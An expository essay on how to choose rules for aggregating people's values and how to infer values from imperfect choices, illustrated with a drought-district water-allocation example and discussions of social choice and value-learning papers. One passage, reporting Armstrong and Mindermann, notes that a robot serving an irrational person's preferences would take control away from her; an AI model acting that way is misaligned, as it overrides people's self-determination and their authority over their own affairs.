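When some voters are much more likely than others to favour change, a majority can vote to replace majority rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, six of ten voters will each favour a change with probability 0.99, and the other four with probability 0.01. The six reformers prefer to require four votes, because that is the smallest number of supporters at which a reformer is more likely than not to be one of them. If only three people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so a given reformer's chance of being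 among them is just under one half. With four supporters, it is close to two thirds. By similar reasoning, the four cautious voters prefer to require eight votes. Majority rule requires six votes, so the six reformers can lower the requirement to four, but the four cautious voters can then raise it. Only the rules requiring seven or eight votes are stable.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. For example, a society might have five voters, three with a 1/2 probability of supporting a change, one with 3/8 and one with 3/16. If a change requires two votes, the two most cautious voters can raise the requirement to three. The other three can then lower it back to two. Requirements of one, four and five are also unstable.

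A stable arrangement is guaranteed to exist if there are only two types of voter, or if the society excludes rules that require less than a majority. A society can also use one rule for ordinary business and another for changing that rule. Majority rule for ordinary business is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. California had the opposite arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

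However, stability under unanimity is easy to achieve. In the example with ten voters, every requirement from four to eight votes would be stable, so the society keeps whichever of these it starts with.

The model also assumes that each person has one vote and cares as much about getting a change she wants as about preventing one she does not want. But the conservation group may fear losing the river far more than the farmers want extra water. Because the model deals with yes-or-no votes, the district cannot use it to decide whether to add or multiply scores. Barbera and Jackson say explicitly that they are not trying to show which constitutions are better.

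### Rules that choose themselves

*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) sets a harder test. People rank several rules, including the one they are using, by the options each would produce. The rule in use passes if it selects itself when applied to those rankings. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it passes for every set of options, every combination of people's rankings of them, and every finite list of rival rules.

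Koray considers rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first. With three or more options, only dictatorships pass the test. For such rules, passing is equivalent to satisfying both the independence condition from Arrow's theorem and strategy-proofness (nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking).

Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example of an ordinary rule failing to choose itself. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Option b wins with 9 points, and a gets 8. The voters then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and a dictatorship of the first voter, who would pick a. Two of the three prefer a to b, so the dictatorship wins. Option b won the first vote because the third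 voter ranked two other options between b and a, which gave b extra points over a. The vote between the two rules has no options in between to add such points.

The district's rescaled scores have the same weakness. With the extra schedule D, which sends all the water down the river, the rescaled sum selects C. Suppose the groups then use the rescaled sum to choose among three rules, the rescaled sum itself (which selects C), the plain sum (A) and the product (B). None of these rules selects D, so D is no longer an option and A again has the highest rescaled total. The groups therefore choose the plain sum.

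The plain sum, the product and the minimum always pass the test, except when there are ties, as long as the scores stay fixed. The plain sum picks the option with the highest total, so no rival rule can pick an option with a higher one, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. Koray's theorem does not exclude them, because it covers only rules that use rankings. Because all three pass, the district cannot use the test to choose among them.

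Koray and Slinko consider the original test too strong, because a rule has to hold up against absurd rivals that no society would use. They admit only efficient rivals, which never pick an option if another would be better for everyone. Under some further conditions, the only rules that pass are dictatorships and "anti-dictatorships", which pick the efficient option that one voter likes least. If the farmers were that voter, the district would get C. Koray and Slinko point out that such a rule gives nobody an unfair advantage, but it would be hard to persuade the farmers to accept it.

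Passing the test in a single case means little. In another of their examples, 19 voters rank four options, and four common voting rules each pick a different one. When the voters use any of these rules to choose among the four rules, it selects itself. This is unavoidable, because each voter ranks the rules in the same order as the options they pick.

In all these models, people judge a rule entirely by what it gets them. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which people instead judge rules on their merits, so someone might oppose dictatorship even if they would gain from it. Koray and Slinko expect a full account to need both kinds of motive.

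### Asking people which principle they prefer

In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose asking people directly about their principles. In their example, Charlie wants a new metro station near his house but is also a utilitarian. If the city puts the stations where most people live, the plan follows his principle but doesn't serve his personal values. Another citizen, Bob, wants an egalitarian principle for hospitals and a utilitarian one for the metro, so a vote on one rule for everything would not capture his view.

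The method, HCVA for short, builds on the regression approach to combining value systems, in which a parameter $p$ runs from 1 (utilitarian) to infinity (egalitarian). It works as follows:

1. Participants state how strongly they prefer one principle to the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who strongly favours equality might give egalitarianism 0.9 and utilitarianism 0.1.
2. The program combines these numbers by regression with $p = 1$, then 1.1, 1.2 and so on. It stops when two successive results differ by less than 0.005.
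3. It averages all the results and picks the $p$ whose result is closest to the average.
4. It uses this $p$ to combine the participants' priorities among values, and then their judgments of how each action affects each value.

The third step, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe it, has a serious flaw because the chosen $p$ depends on how the answers are spread out, not on which principle people favour. If three participants rate egalitarianism at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the combined rating is 0.8 at $p = 1$ and falls towards 0.75 as $p$ grows. If they reverse their views and rate it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the combined rating starts at 0.2 and rises towards 0.25. The second set of results mirrors the first, so the program picks the same $p$ for three egalitarians as for three utilitarians. If everybody rates egalitarianism at 0.9, all the results are equal, so the program stops at once and $p$ stays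 at the utilitarian end. The program may include a step that the paper omits, so a designer should check this before telling residents that their answers determine the principle.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, using each country's average answers. The two values were tradition and hedonism, which they measured by how important respondents found it to follow customs and to have a good time. The action was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. Respondents counted as egalitarian if they agreed that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society, and as utilitarian if they disagreed. Most countries had more egalitarian than utilitarian respondents. In Austria, for example, 1,394 were egalitarian and 188 were utilitarian.

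HCVA produced $p = 2.5$. The researchers compared its consensus with a utilitarian one, an approximately egalitarian one with $p = 10$, one from a method that uses several values of $p$ at once, and one at the *transition point*, the $p$ at which the consensus becomes closer to the egalitarian extreme than to the utilitarian one. For each country, they ranked these consensuses by their distance from the country's value system, treated the closest as its first choice, and also calculated Borda scores from the full ranking.

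| Method | $p$ | First choices | Borda score | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several $p$ at once | – | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |

HCVA won both votes but had a larger median distance than two of its competitors. When the researchers treated each respondent as a participant, 23,004 people ranked HCVA first, and the transition point came second with 11,119.

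A program inferred these people's votes from distances; none of them actually voted. The results of the two leading methods also differ so little that the district would hardly notice. To two decimal places, HCVA and the transition point give the same figures for how the benefit scheme affects both values, and the preference for tradition over hedonism is 0.36 under HCVA and 0.35 under the transition point. The paper reports that support for the scheme is 0 under HCVA and −0.02 under the transition point, but its own formula gives about −0.004 for both.

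The researchers then replaced the survey answers about principles with eight artificial sets. HCVA beat the transition point only in the set where people's preferred principles strongly supported their personal values. It lost in the other seven, for example by 4 first choices to 15 when everyone was utilitarian and by 3 to 15 when the principles worked against people's values. The transition point does not use people's views on principles, so in those seven cases asking for those views made the result less representative by this measure.

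The measure is a poor test of the method, though, because it compares only personal values and leaves out principles. Charlie would count as dissatisfied with a metro plan that he supports on principle. Trevorrow and Ajmeri state that HCVA does best on every metric when the metrics include principles, but a method that optimises for those preferences should score well on metrics that include them. The experiment does not show whether people are more willing to accept a result after being asked about their principles, and researchers would have to ask them to find out.

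HCVA also leaves much of the choice to the designer, who decides that two principles sit at opposite ends of a line, which survey question represents them, and when the search for $p$ stops. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that a larger stopping threshold pushes the result towards lower values of $p$. The survey question is also a weak proxy for the principles, since a person may want small differences in living standards and still think the majority should decide how much tradition matters.

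### Choosing without knowing your position

A member of a minority might exaggerate how egalitarian he is to give his own values more weight. Trevorrow and Ajmeri set this problem aside by assuming that respondents answered behind a *veil of ignorance*, although a survey does nothing to create one. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

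The district could create a thin veil of ignorance by choosing its rule in winter, before anyone has drawn up schedules or knows how dry the summer will be. Barbera and Jackson's voters are in a similar position, since they know their general leanings but not what they will want on a particular proposal. Choosing early helps, but farmers will still know that they are farmers and can guess which rule will favour them.

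A perfect veil would remove people's bias towards their own group, but they could still disagree about how much risk to take. If someone has an equal chance of being in each of the three groups, the expected scores are 5.7 for A, 5.3 for B and 5 for C. A person who maximises expected utility will choose A, and therefore the sum, as Harsanyi argued. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of their society would protect themselves against the worst position, which favours C. People behind the veil also need to know whether they have an equal chance of being in each group or of being each person, which makes a large difference if there are many farmers and few conservationists. And as Barbera and Jackson note, a rule adopted behind the veil will last only if it is self-stable once people know which group they are in.

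### Principles that people can share

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggests looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, an idea he and Geoff Keeling developed in a 2025 paper. In LaCroix's summary, people do not have to agree on values if they agree on a decision procedure that they regard as legitimate because it is inclusive, transparent and fair. The farmers might support a procedure because it protects their water rights from sudden changes, and the conservation group because it takes the river into account.

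People are more likely to agree on such a principle if it is general, but a general principle excludes fewer rules. LaCroix observes that values broad enough for everyone to share, such as justice and welfare, are too coarse to serve as objectives for a system. Principles for choosing a rule can have the same problem. All three groups could agree that the district should treat their claims fairly, but the farmers could then cite fairness in favour of the sum and the conservation group could cite it in favour of the minimum. A shared principle would still rule out a dictatorship, or a procedure that excludes the fishing village without giving a reason.

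LaCroix adds that agreeing on a procedure does not fix a badly specified objective or give people the information they need to check the system. He also doubts that real institutions can be completely fair, because some participants always have more power and expertise than others. A farmers' association that can afford a hydrologist will have more influence on an open consultation than households that cannot.

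Reaching this kind of agreement also takes time. Resource-rational contractualism, a proposal for approximating what people would agree to, starts from this fact.

### A choice that others can challenge

The designer can also choose the rule alone, publish it and let others contest it. This fits LaCroix's view that alignment requires continuing governance. He mentions audits, independent evaluation and duties to report incidents as ways to spread information, and public consultation and stakeholder representation as ways to spread authority.

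For the district, disclosure should include the drought table, which shows that maximising total welfare leaves the conservation group with a score of 1 when another rule would give it 4 or 5. A statement that the software "maximises total welfare" would not reveal this. The designer should also say who has standing, how he obtained the scores and what would have happened under the rules he rejected. In weeks when every reasonable rule selects the same schedule, the groups need not argue about which rule to use.

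A right to object does little if the designer judges the objections, so someone else, such as an elected water council, needs the power to change the rule. The council has its own voting rule, which adds another step to the regress, but the regress ends there, at an institution that residents already use and whose members they can vote out. This seems the most workable option for the district because it needs no prior agreement and can begin on the first day. However, it gives the designer an advantage, since people have to notice a problem and organise before anything changes.

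### How people can bias the result

Baum uses the term *manipulation* for any action that changes society's aggregate values to suit the person who takes it. Designers can manipulate standing by counting only their allies, measurement by asking loaded questions, and aggregation by drawing group boundaries to their own advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander. In the drought district, a designer who wants A could count each farm as a stakeholder but lump all the households together, or he could choose the sum. Baum argues that because several options are ethically defensible, a designer can find the one that gives him the result he wants and defend it with respectable arguments.

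Others can manipulate a system after it is running. Baum's most extreme example is an attacker who kills everyone with opposing values, so that a system designed to follow the values of living people follows his. Less violent methods include disinformation and keeping people away from the polls. If AI systems had standing, someone could gain votes by copying software. Baum also argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, would have a larger share in any aggregate if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

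Under this broad definition, some manipulation is good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing. Baum offers three grounds for approving or condemning a manipulation: whether the existing collective process supports it, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether it is good according to some independent ethical theory. The second ground on its own gives no reason to condemn the killer, because the dead have no standing in a system that counts the living. The first also gives no reason to condemn him in a country whose laws do not come from a collective process. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard that does not depend on aggregate values.

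One of his suggestions is a hybrid, in which collective choice operates within limits set outside it. Trevorrow and Ajmeri similarly propose keeping prohibitions like those in the European Convention on Human Rights out of the aggregation. In the district, a guaranteed minimum of drinking water would be such a limit. Somebody would still have to choose the limits, but a group could not remove them by flooding a survey with responses.

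Baum's evidence is mostly analogies with elections and political violence. He says the few existing AI systems of this kind are mainly for research, so he cannot show how often people manipulate them. But some methods of manipulation need no advanced technology, and in a fight over water people would have a motive to use them.

### When to reopen the choice

A rule that suits the people who adopt it may not suit those who live under it later. Six reformers with the same leanings would be content with majority rule. If Barbera and Jackson's four cautious voters join them, majority rule is no longer stable, even though no one's preferences have changed.

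*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to notice such changes. A system of people, organisations and software is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its members' values and the norms that govern them support each other. It can lose this equilibrium when people join or leave, their values shift, or new technology or regulation changes the circumstances. Some people discover what they value only when they have to act on it. A norm can also become outdated, like a vaccination requirement after the pandemic has ended.

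The researchers suggest watching for repeated violations, formal challenges and falling trust in institutions. A single violation may mean nothing. High compliance can be misleading too, since farmers may all observe the ban on noon irrigation because they fear the fine, not because they accept the ban. The researchers would therefore also record how fair and how burdensome people find a norm, and let them test its limits through low-risk violations that they have to justify.

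They propose combining such signs into indices for individuals, groups and the whole system, and finding the thresholds at which a shift in values should lead to new norms. If norms change too slowly, they become irrelevant and people stop trusting them, but if they change too quickly, people can no longer coordinate.

This is a research agenda with no tested index or threshold. An index for a whole group must also combine its members' dissatisfaction, which again requires choosing between a sum and a minimum.

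Another problem with the definition is that a system can reach equilibrium by changing its members' values as well as its norms. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to reflect on their values when these conflict with the norms, because an organisation that adapts to every passing demand would never settle. They add that this reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism. But if a district wore down the conservation group until it stopped caring about the river, the district would score well on an index of agreement, while Baum would count this as manipulation. The district should therefore record what led people to change their values, such as new evidence about the fish or the threat of losing their own water.

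Until someone has tested such indices, the district can set simpler conditions in advance for reviewing the rule. It could do so every few years, and earlier if its membership changes substantially or many people break the same norm in one season. Barbera and Jackson's results support requiring more votes to change the rule than to decide ordinary business. But a change should not require unanimity, because one satisfied group could then keep the designer's first choice in place indefinitely.

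## How can people's values be inferred when their choices are not optimal?

The rules for combining values need scores, rankings or weights as inputs, and a designer often has to infer these from what people do. A farmer who keeps his father's irrigation schedule because he has no time to rethink it may still care a lot about the river. To infer this from his pumping records, a program needs a model of how his values lead to his choices, including the mistaken ones.

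### The noisy-choice model

The most common model in machine learning is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name from a formula in physics. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets it out, the probability that a person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks the best option. One interpretation fits bounded rationality well: finding out which option is best takes energy, and she has only so much of it to spend.

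With two options, only the gap $\Delta$ between their utilities matters:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

Suppose a resident answers many questions about pairs of water schedules that differ in the same way, and 73% of the time she picks the one that leaves more water in the river. A gap $\Delta$ of 1 with a $\beta$ of 1 predicts this, but so does a gap of 10 with a $\beta$ of 0.1. She may care mildly and choose carefully, or care ten times as much and choose carelessly. Asking her more questions of this kind will estimate the 73% more precisely but won't distinguish these explanations, because her answers depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$.

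A designer who sets $\beta$ to 1 for everybody will therefore conclude that people who make more mistakes care less about the outcome. Suppose a nurse prefers schedule X by a gap of 3 but answers the questionnaire between shifts, with a $\beta$ of 0.2, so she picks X 65% of the time. A retired farmer prefers schedule Y by a gap of 1 and takes his time, with a $\beta$ of 1, so he picks Y 73% of the time. If the program assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both, it infers gaps of 0.6 and 1. A rule that sums utilities then selects Y, although the true gaps favour X by 3 to 1. People who are tired, busy or confused by the questions therefore lose influence. A rule that uses only rankings would avoid this error, but it would ignore how strongly anyone cares.

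The model works better for comparing one person's values with each other. Since $\beta$ multiplies all of a resident's value weights, if she weighs the river twice as heavily as the harvest, she will still appear to do so, however noisy her choices. But this holds only if she is equally careful in all her choices. If a farmer cares equally about crops and fish, but his $\beta$ is 1 for questions about crops and 0.25 for questions about fish, he will seem to care four times as much about crops.

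### Mistakes that don't average out

The model treats errors as random, but human errors often have a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if a program assumes errors are random, repeated mistakes of the same kind distort its inferences.

Suppose a farmer values irrigating at night 1 unit more than irrigating at noon, and $\beta$ is 1, but he pumps at noon for thirty days in a row out of habit. Given his actual preference, the model assigns this a probability of less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>. The program will therefore infer that he prefers noon, and another month of the same habit will only strengthen that inference.

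One remedy is to include known biases in the model. Some programs infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. But they will still treat any bias they don't model as a preference. Ideally, a program would learn from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go wrong.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann show that people's values can't be inferred from non-optimal choices without further assumptions. They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into a *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every state. All her skill and biases are in the planner. A program that infers her values has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which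 $p(R) = \pi$.

They make this as easy as possible by assuming that the program already knows the environment and the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do. Even so, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns $\pi$ regardless. For the farmer, the possible explanations include these:

- He wants nothing at all, and pumps the way he does anyway.
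- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, and he always does what he wants.
- At every moment he wants to do anything except what he is doing, and he always does what he wants least.

A scientist would normally reject these silly explanations in favor of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying the planner to the reward function takes only a short instruction, and any pair that fits will then produce the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each silly explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

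There is also a more dangerous alternative. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so anyone can take a sensible explanation, reverse both parts, and get another that fits equally well and is almost equally simple. A farmer who wants good harvests and a healthy river, and makes some mistakes in pursuing them, becomes a farmer who wants to ruin both and is very bad at it. A program that accepted the second explanation would try to help him by draining the river.

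These results assume a "reasonable" computer language, in which the few operations involved have short programs. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The simplicity test also fails when it counts computing time as well as program length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the silly ones. An explanation that captured people's biases would have to include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when they hear an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it, the reversed farmer example shows why we can't rely on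 simplicity.

### What further assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inference, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The result applies to human observers too, so these observers must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones will be enough for a program to infer the rest. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would already exclude the reversed farmer.

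How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they value. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which motive she had if they knew what each step referred to, but that is hard to know for a human brain.

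*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the missing assumption is resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, a program can be designed to account for certain kinds of mistakes, such as relying on habits to avoid planning, and to give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This excludes some of the strange explanations. A farmer who wanted nothing would not bother to follow a complicated schedule, and one who wanted to ruin his harvest could do so more effectively by choosing at random.

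But the farmer who always wants exactly what he is doing is perfectly resource-rational, because he never needs to plan. To rule him out, the designer must also assume something about what people want, for instance that the farmer's utility depends on a few things such as crop yield and the river's flow.

Even then, the problem of the 73% returns in another form. Suppose rethinking the schedule would bring a benefit the farmer values at $b$ and take time and effort he values at $c$. He keeps the schedule if $b$ is less than $c$, so a farmer with a $b$ of 1 and a $c$ of 2 behaves like one with a $b$ of 10 and a $c$ of 20. The district would need separate evidence about $c$, which it could get by looking at what he does in winter. If he has weeks to spare and still doesn't change the schedule, lack of time is a poor explanation.

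Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases as good adaptations to the environment in which humans evolved assumes that our goals are roughly those of evolution. This objection is weaker against an analysis of the farmer's present constraints, because that analysis doesn't need to mention evolution.

A program that could separate the farmer's wants from his mistakes would create a new problem, because it would have a reason to overrule him whenever it predicted a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and that their formal model does not yet include self-determination. If farmers want to run their own farms, the designer has to include that wish among their values.

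### Learning groundings and weights

The value-learning method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues makes two strong assumptions. The first is that people choose according to their value systems and consider anything else only to break ties. The second is that a value system is a weighted sum of the scores for each value, with no negative weights. The program first learns what each value means and then how much each person cares about it.

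To teach the program a value, experts compare pairs of paths and state how much better one serves the value than the other. They express this as a number $y$ between 0 and 1. If the paths have scores $A$ and $A'$, then

$$y = \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + e^{A'}}.$$

This is the noisy-choice formula with a $\beta$ of 1, except that $y$ measures how strong a preference is instead of how often a choice is made. Training adjusts a neural network's scores until the formula reproduces the experts' numbers. Because the experts report the size of the gap directly, this method avoids confusing how much people care with how carefully they choose.

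Experts may find it hard to give such numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest calculating them from ratings. If an expert rates two paths 4 and 2, $y$ is 0.88. If she has the same opinion but rates them 8 and 4 on a scale twice as long, $y$ is 0.98 and the network learns a gap twice as large. A designer should therefore use the same scale for every value.

The program then estimates a person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with initial weights, calculates how someone with those weights would behave, and compares how often that person and the real one take each action in each state. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process until the two match closely.

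The first test was a simulated fire in a tall building. The two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving people even at great personal risk. The learned groundings predicted over 98% of preferences between randomly chosen paths, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. But the simulated firefighters' choices were noisy in the same way that the learning program assumes, and the program was given their complete policies. The test therefore shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

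In the second test, simulated drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, guided by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the groundings almost perfectly but got some of the weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The learned weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random routes, and led to routes with nearly the same average scores. Fast roads also save fuel in this network, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort behaves much like one who also cares about the environment. Across all ten kinds of driver, the learned weights predicted 95% to 99.8% of preferences.

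The mistake is harmless in a navigation app that only has to find a route for this driver. It matters if a city uses the weights to represent him in another decision, such as whether to close a fast road to protect a wetland. The city would assume that sustainability makes up 15% of what he cares about, when he doesn't care about it at all. High predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, unless the values conflicted in the choices the program learned from.

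### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a Swiss survey in which 388 passengers each made nine choices between two train journeys, 3,492 choices in all. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains (headway). The researchers assumed that passengers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort.

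The method starts with a few value systems that share a grounding. It assigns each passenger to the value system that best predicts their choices, adjusts each value system to fit its passengers, and repeats these two steps. To avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping, it also makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It favors value systems that predict choices well but differ from each other.

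A single value system matched 80.7% of the choices on average, and three matched 84.5%. With three, about 262 passengers cared almost entirely about comfort. About 88 time-savers gave time a weight of 0.70 and comfort 0.26, and about 38 cost-savers gave cost a weight of 0.89. Journey purpose, which the program had no data on, provides some evidence that the groups are real. Among the time-savers, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all passengers, and 16% of the cost-savers were going shopping, compared with 8% overall.

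The meaning of "comfort" is less certain. The learned groundings agreed perfectly with the examples, but the researchers had produced those examples from their own definitions, without asking the passengers. They counted a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where neither journey was better on both, the program could rank them either way. The single value system gave comfort practically all the weight, and the researchers suspect that the program exploited this freedom. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever helped to predict the choices, and the result is not evidence that passengers want physical comforts such as softer seats.

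About 15% of the choices still went against the three value systems. A passenger who made such a choice may have misread the timetable, or may have cared about something not on the list, such as arriving before dark. The method can't distinguish these cases because it counts both as disagreement with the value system.

### Choices and written reasons

An obvious way to find out why someone chose something is to ask them. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), combined the choices and written reasons of the 1,376 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, they hold that someone who values a thing will treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If choices and reasons conflict, their methods prioritize the reasons. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann to justify not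 relying on choices alone.

They start with a table of which values are relevant to which policies. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if participants' reasons for choosing that policy mentioned it at least 20 times. Each value then gets the points that a participant gave to the policies it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first, or joint first, for every participant, however they divided their points.

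Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 40 to leaving it to the market. Her only written reason is that inhabitants should be able to decide for themselves. In the table, all five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation are relevant to the second. If her values are inferred only by adding up her points, these three score 100 each, and self-determination ties with nature for last place at 60.

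The most important new method finds the values that rank above the one she mentioned and stops counting them as relevant to the policy she was explaining. This reduces cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation to 40 each. A second method uses her reason to break the tie between self-determination and nature. The value she wrote about moves from joint last to first.

Two evaluators, who did not know how the methods worked, read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the questions where the evaluators agreed, the full combination of methods matched their answers 3.31 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. Simply counting how often a participant mentioned each value also did much better than using choices alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the participants' reasons in any form.

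The figure of 3.31 does not apply to participants in general, because the evaluators compared only values that the methods ranked differently. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, which favours methods that give priority to reasons. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 questions that both answered. If two informed readers disagree this often about what a person values, the program has no firm standard to match. Nobody asked the participants themselves, although Siebert and colleagues suggest doing so in future.

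Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to written reasons, because writing is behaviour too, and a program has to assume that people mean what they write. A farmer who wants more water may well write about fairness, and some psychologists think that people often make up reasons after deciding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that reasons can still justify an action even if they did not cause it. This is a good answer if the district wants to know which values people are prepared to defend in public, but not if it wants to predict how they will behave.

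### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

The same survey, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes the more basic objection that a preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't record why. Suppose a resident prefers schedule B to schedule A because B leaves more water in the river. She may be thinking of the fish, or of the view from her house. If the district then proposes a concrete channel that is good for fish but ugly, it would have to know her reasons, not just her past preferences, to predict what she will think of it.

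Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from their values when they have to choose. In their account, people first *evaluate* the options by separate standards such as beauty or helpfulness, then *commensurate* the results by weighing them against each other as far as they can, and finally *decide*.

The second stage may fail. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equally. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

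If she picked each country half the time, the noisy-choice model would wrongly infer that she values them equally. One could check by making one option slightly better, say by adding a small sum of money. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer that option, while someone who can't compare the two may be as undecided as before. But a person with a very low $\beta$ would also still choose each about half the time, so she would have to explain her choices even with this test.

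People who want to infer values can accept much of this. The value-learning methods go beyond preferences because they keep the score for each value separate from the weights, but they cannot leave two options uncompared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list representations that can, such as giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. They also concede that a single reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Managing a reservoir might be such a task, if the residents agree to make those trade-offs.

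Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal also still requires inference, and makes it harder. A program has to infer a person's standards, how she weighs them and how she decides, instead of just a planner and a reward function. They admit that decisions alone may not contain enough information for this, and suggest drawing on language models, which seem to pick up much of the meaning of evaluative words from human text. But a model that has learned what people usually mean by "fair" may not have learned what these farmers mean by it.

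The district also has to release some water every morning, even when residents can't say which value should give way. An inferred weight is useful then, as long as nobody mistakes it for the residents' settled opinion. Siebert and colleagues envisage a program that tells a person its guess about their values and asks whether it is correct. In the district, it could tell the farmer that he seems to care little about the river and ask whether that is true. He might answer that he hasn't had time to change the schedule.

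## What goes wrong when the assessor cannot examine every course of action?

Even if the district knew exactly what its residents value, someone would still have to do the calculation. With $b$ options at each step, there are $b^l$ paths of $l$ steps. Three possible releases a day gave 206 trillion paths for a thirty-day month, and planning for ten more days multiplies that by 59,049.

Having many paths does not always make the calculation hard, though. Suppose the reservoir has 100 possible water levels and the score of a path is the average of its steps' scores. For each day and level, a program can store how many paths lead there and the sum of their scores so far. It can then process all paths that reach the same level on the same day together. The exact average over the 206 trillion paths takes about 30 × 100 × 3 = 9,000 updates. A program can therefore compute an average without listing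 every path, although Barez and Torr attribute the intractability of large models to the number of paths.

The number of states is harder to get around. Computer scientists who check whether a model of a system has some required property call this problem *state-space explosion*, and *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) describes a general solution as unlikely. The tax simulation by Montes and Sierra has 200 agents, so recording each agent's wealth in just ten bands would give 10<sup>200</sup> possible combinations. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, survey the usual workaround, which is to simulate a limited number of runs and draw statistical conclusions from them.

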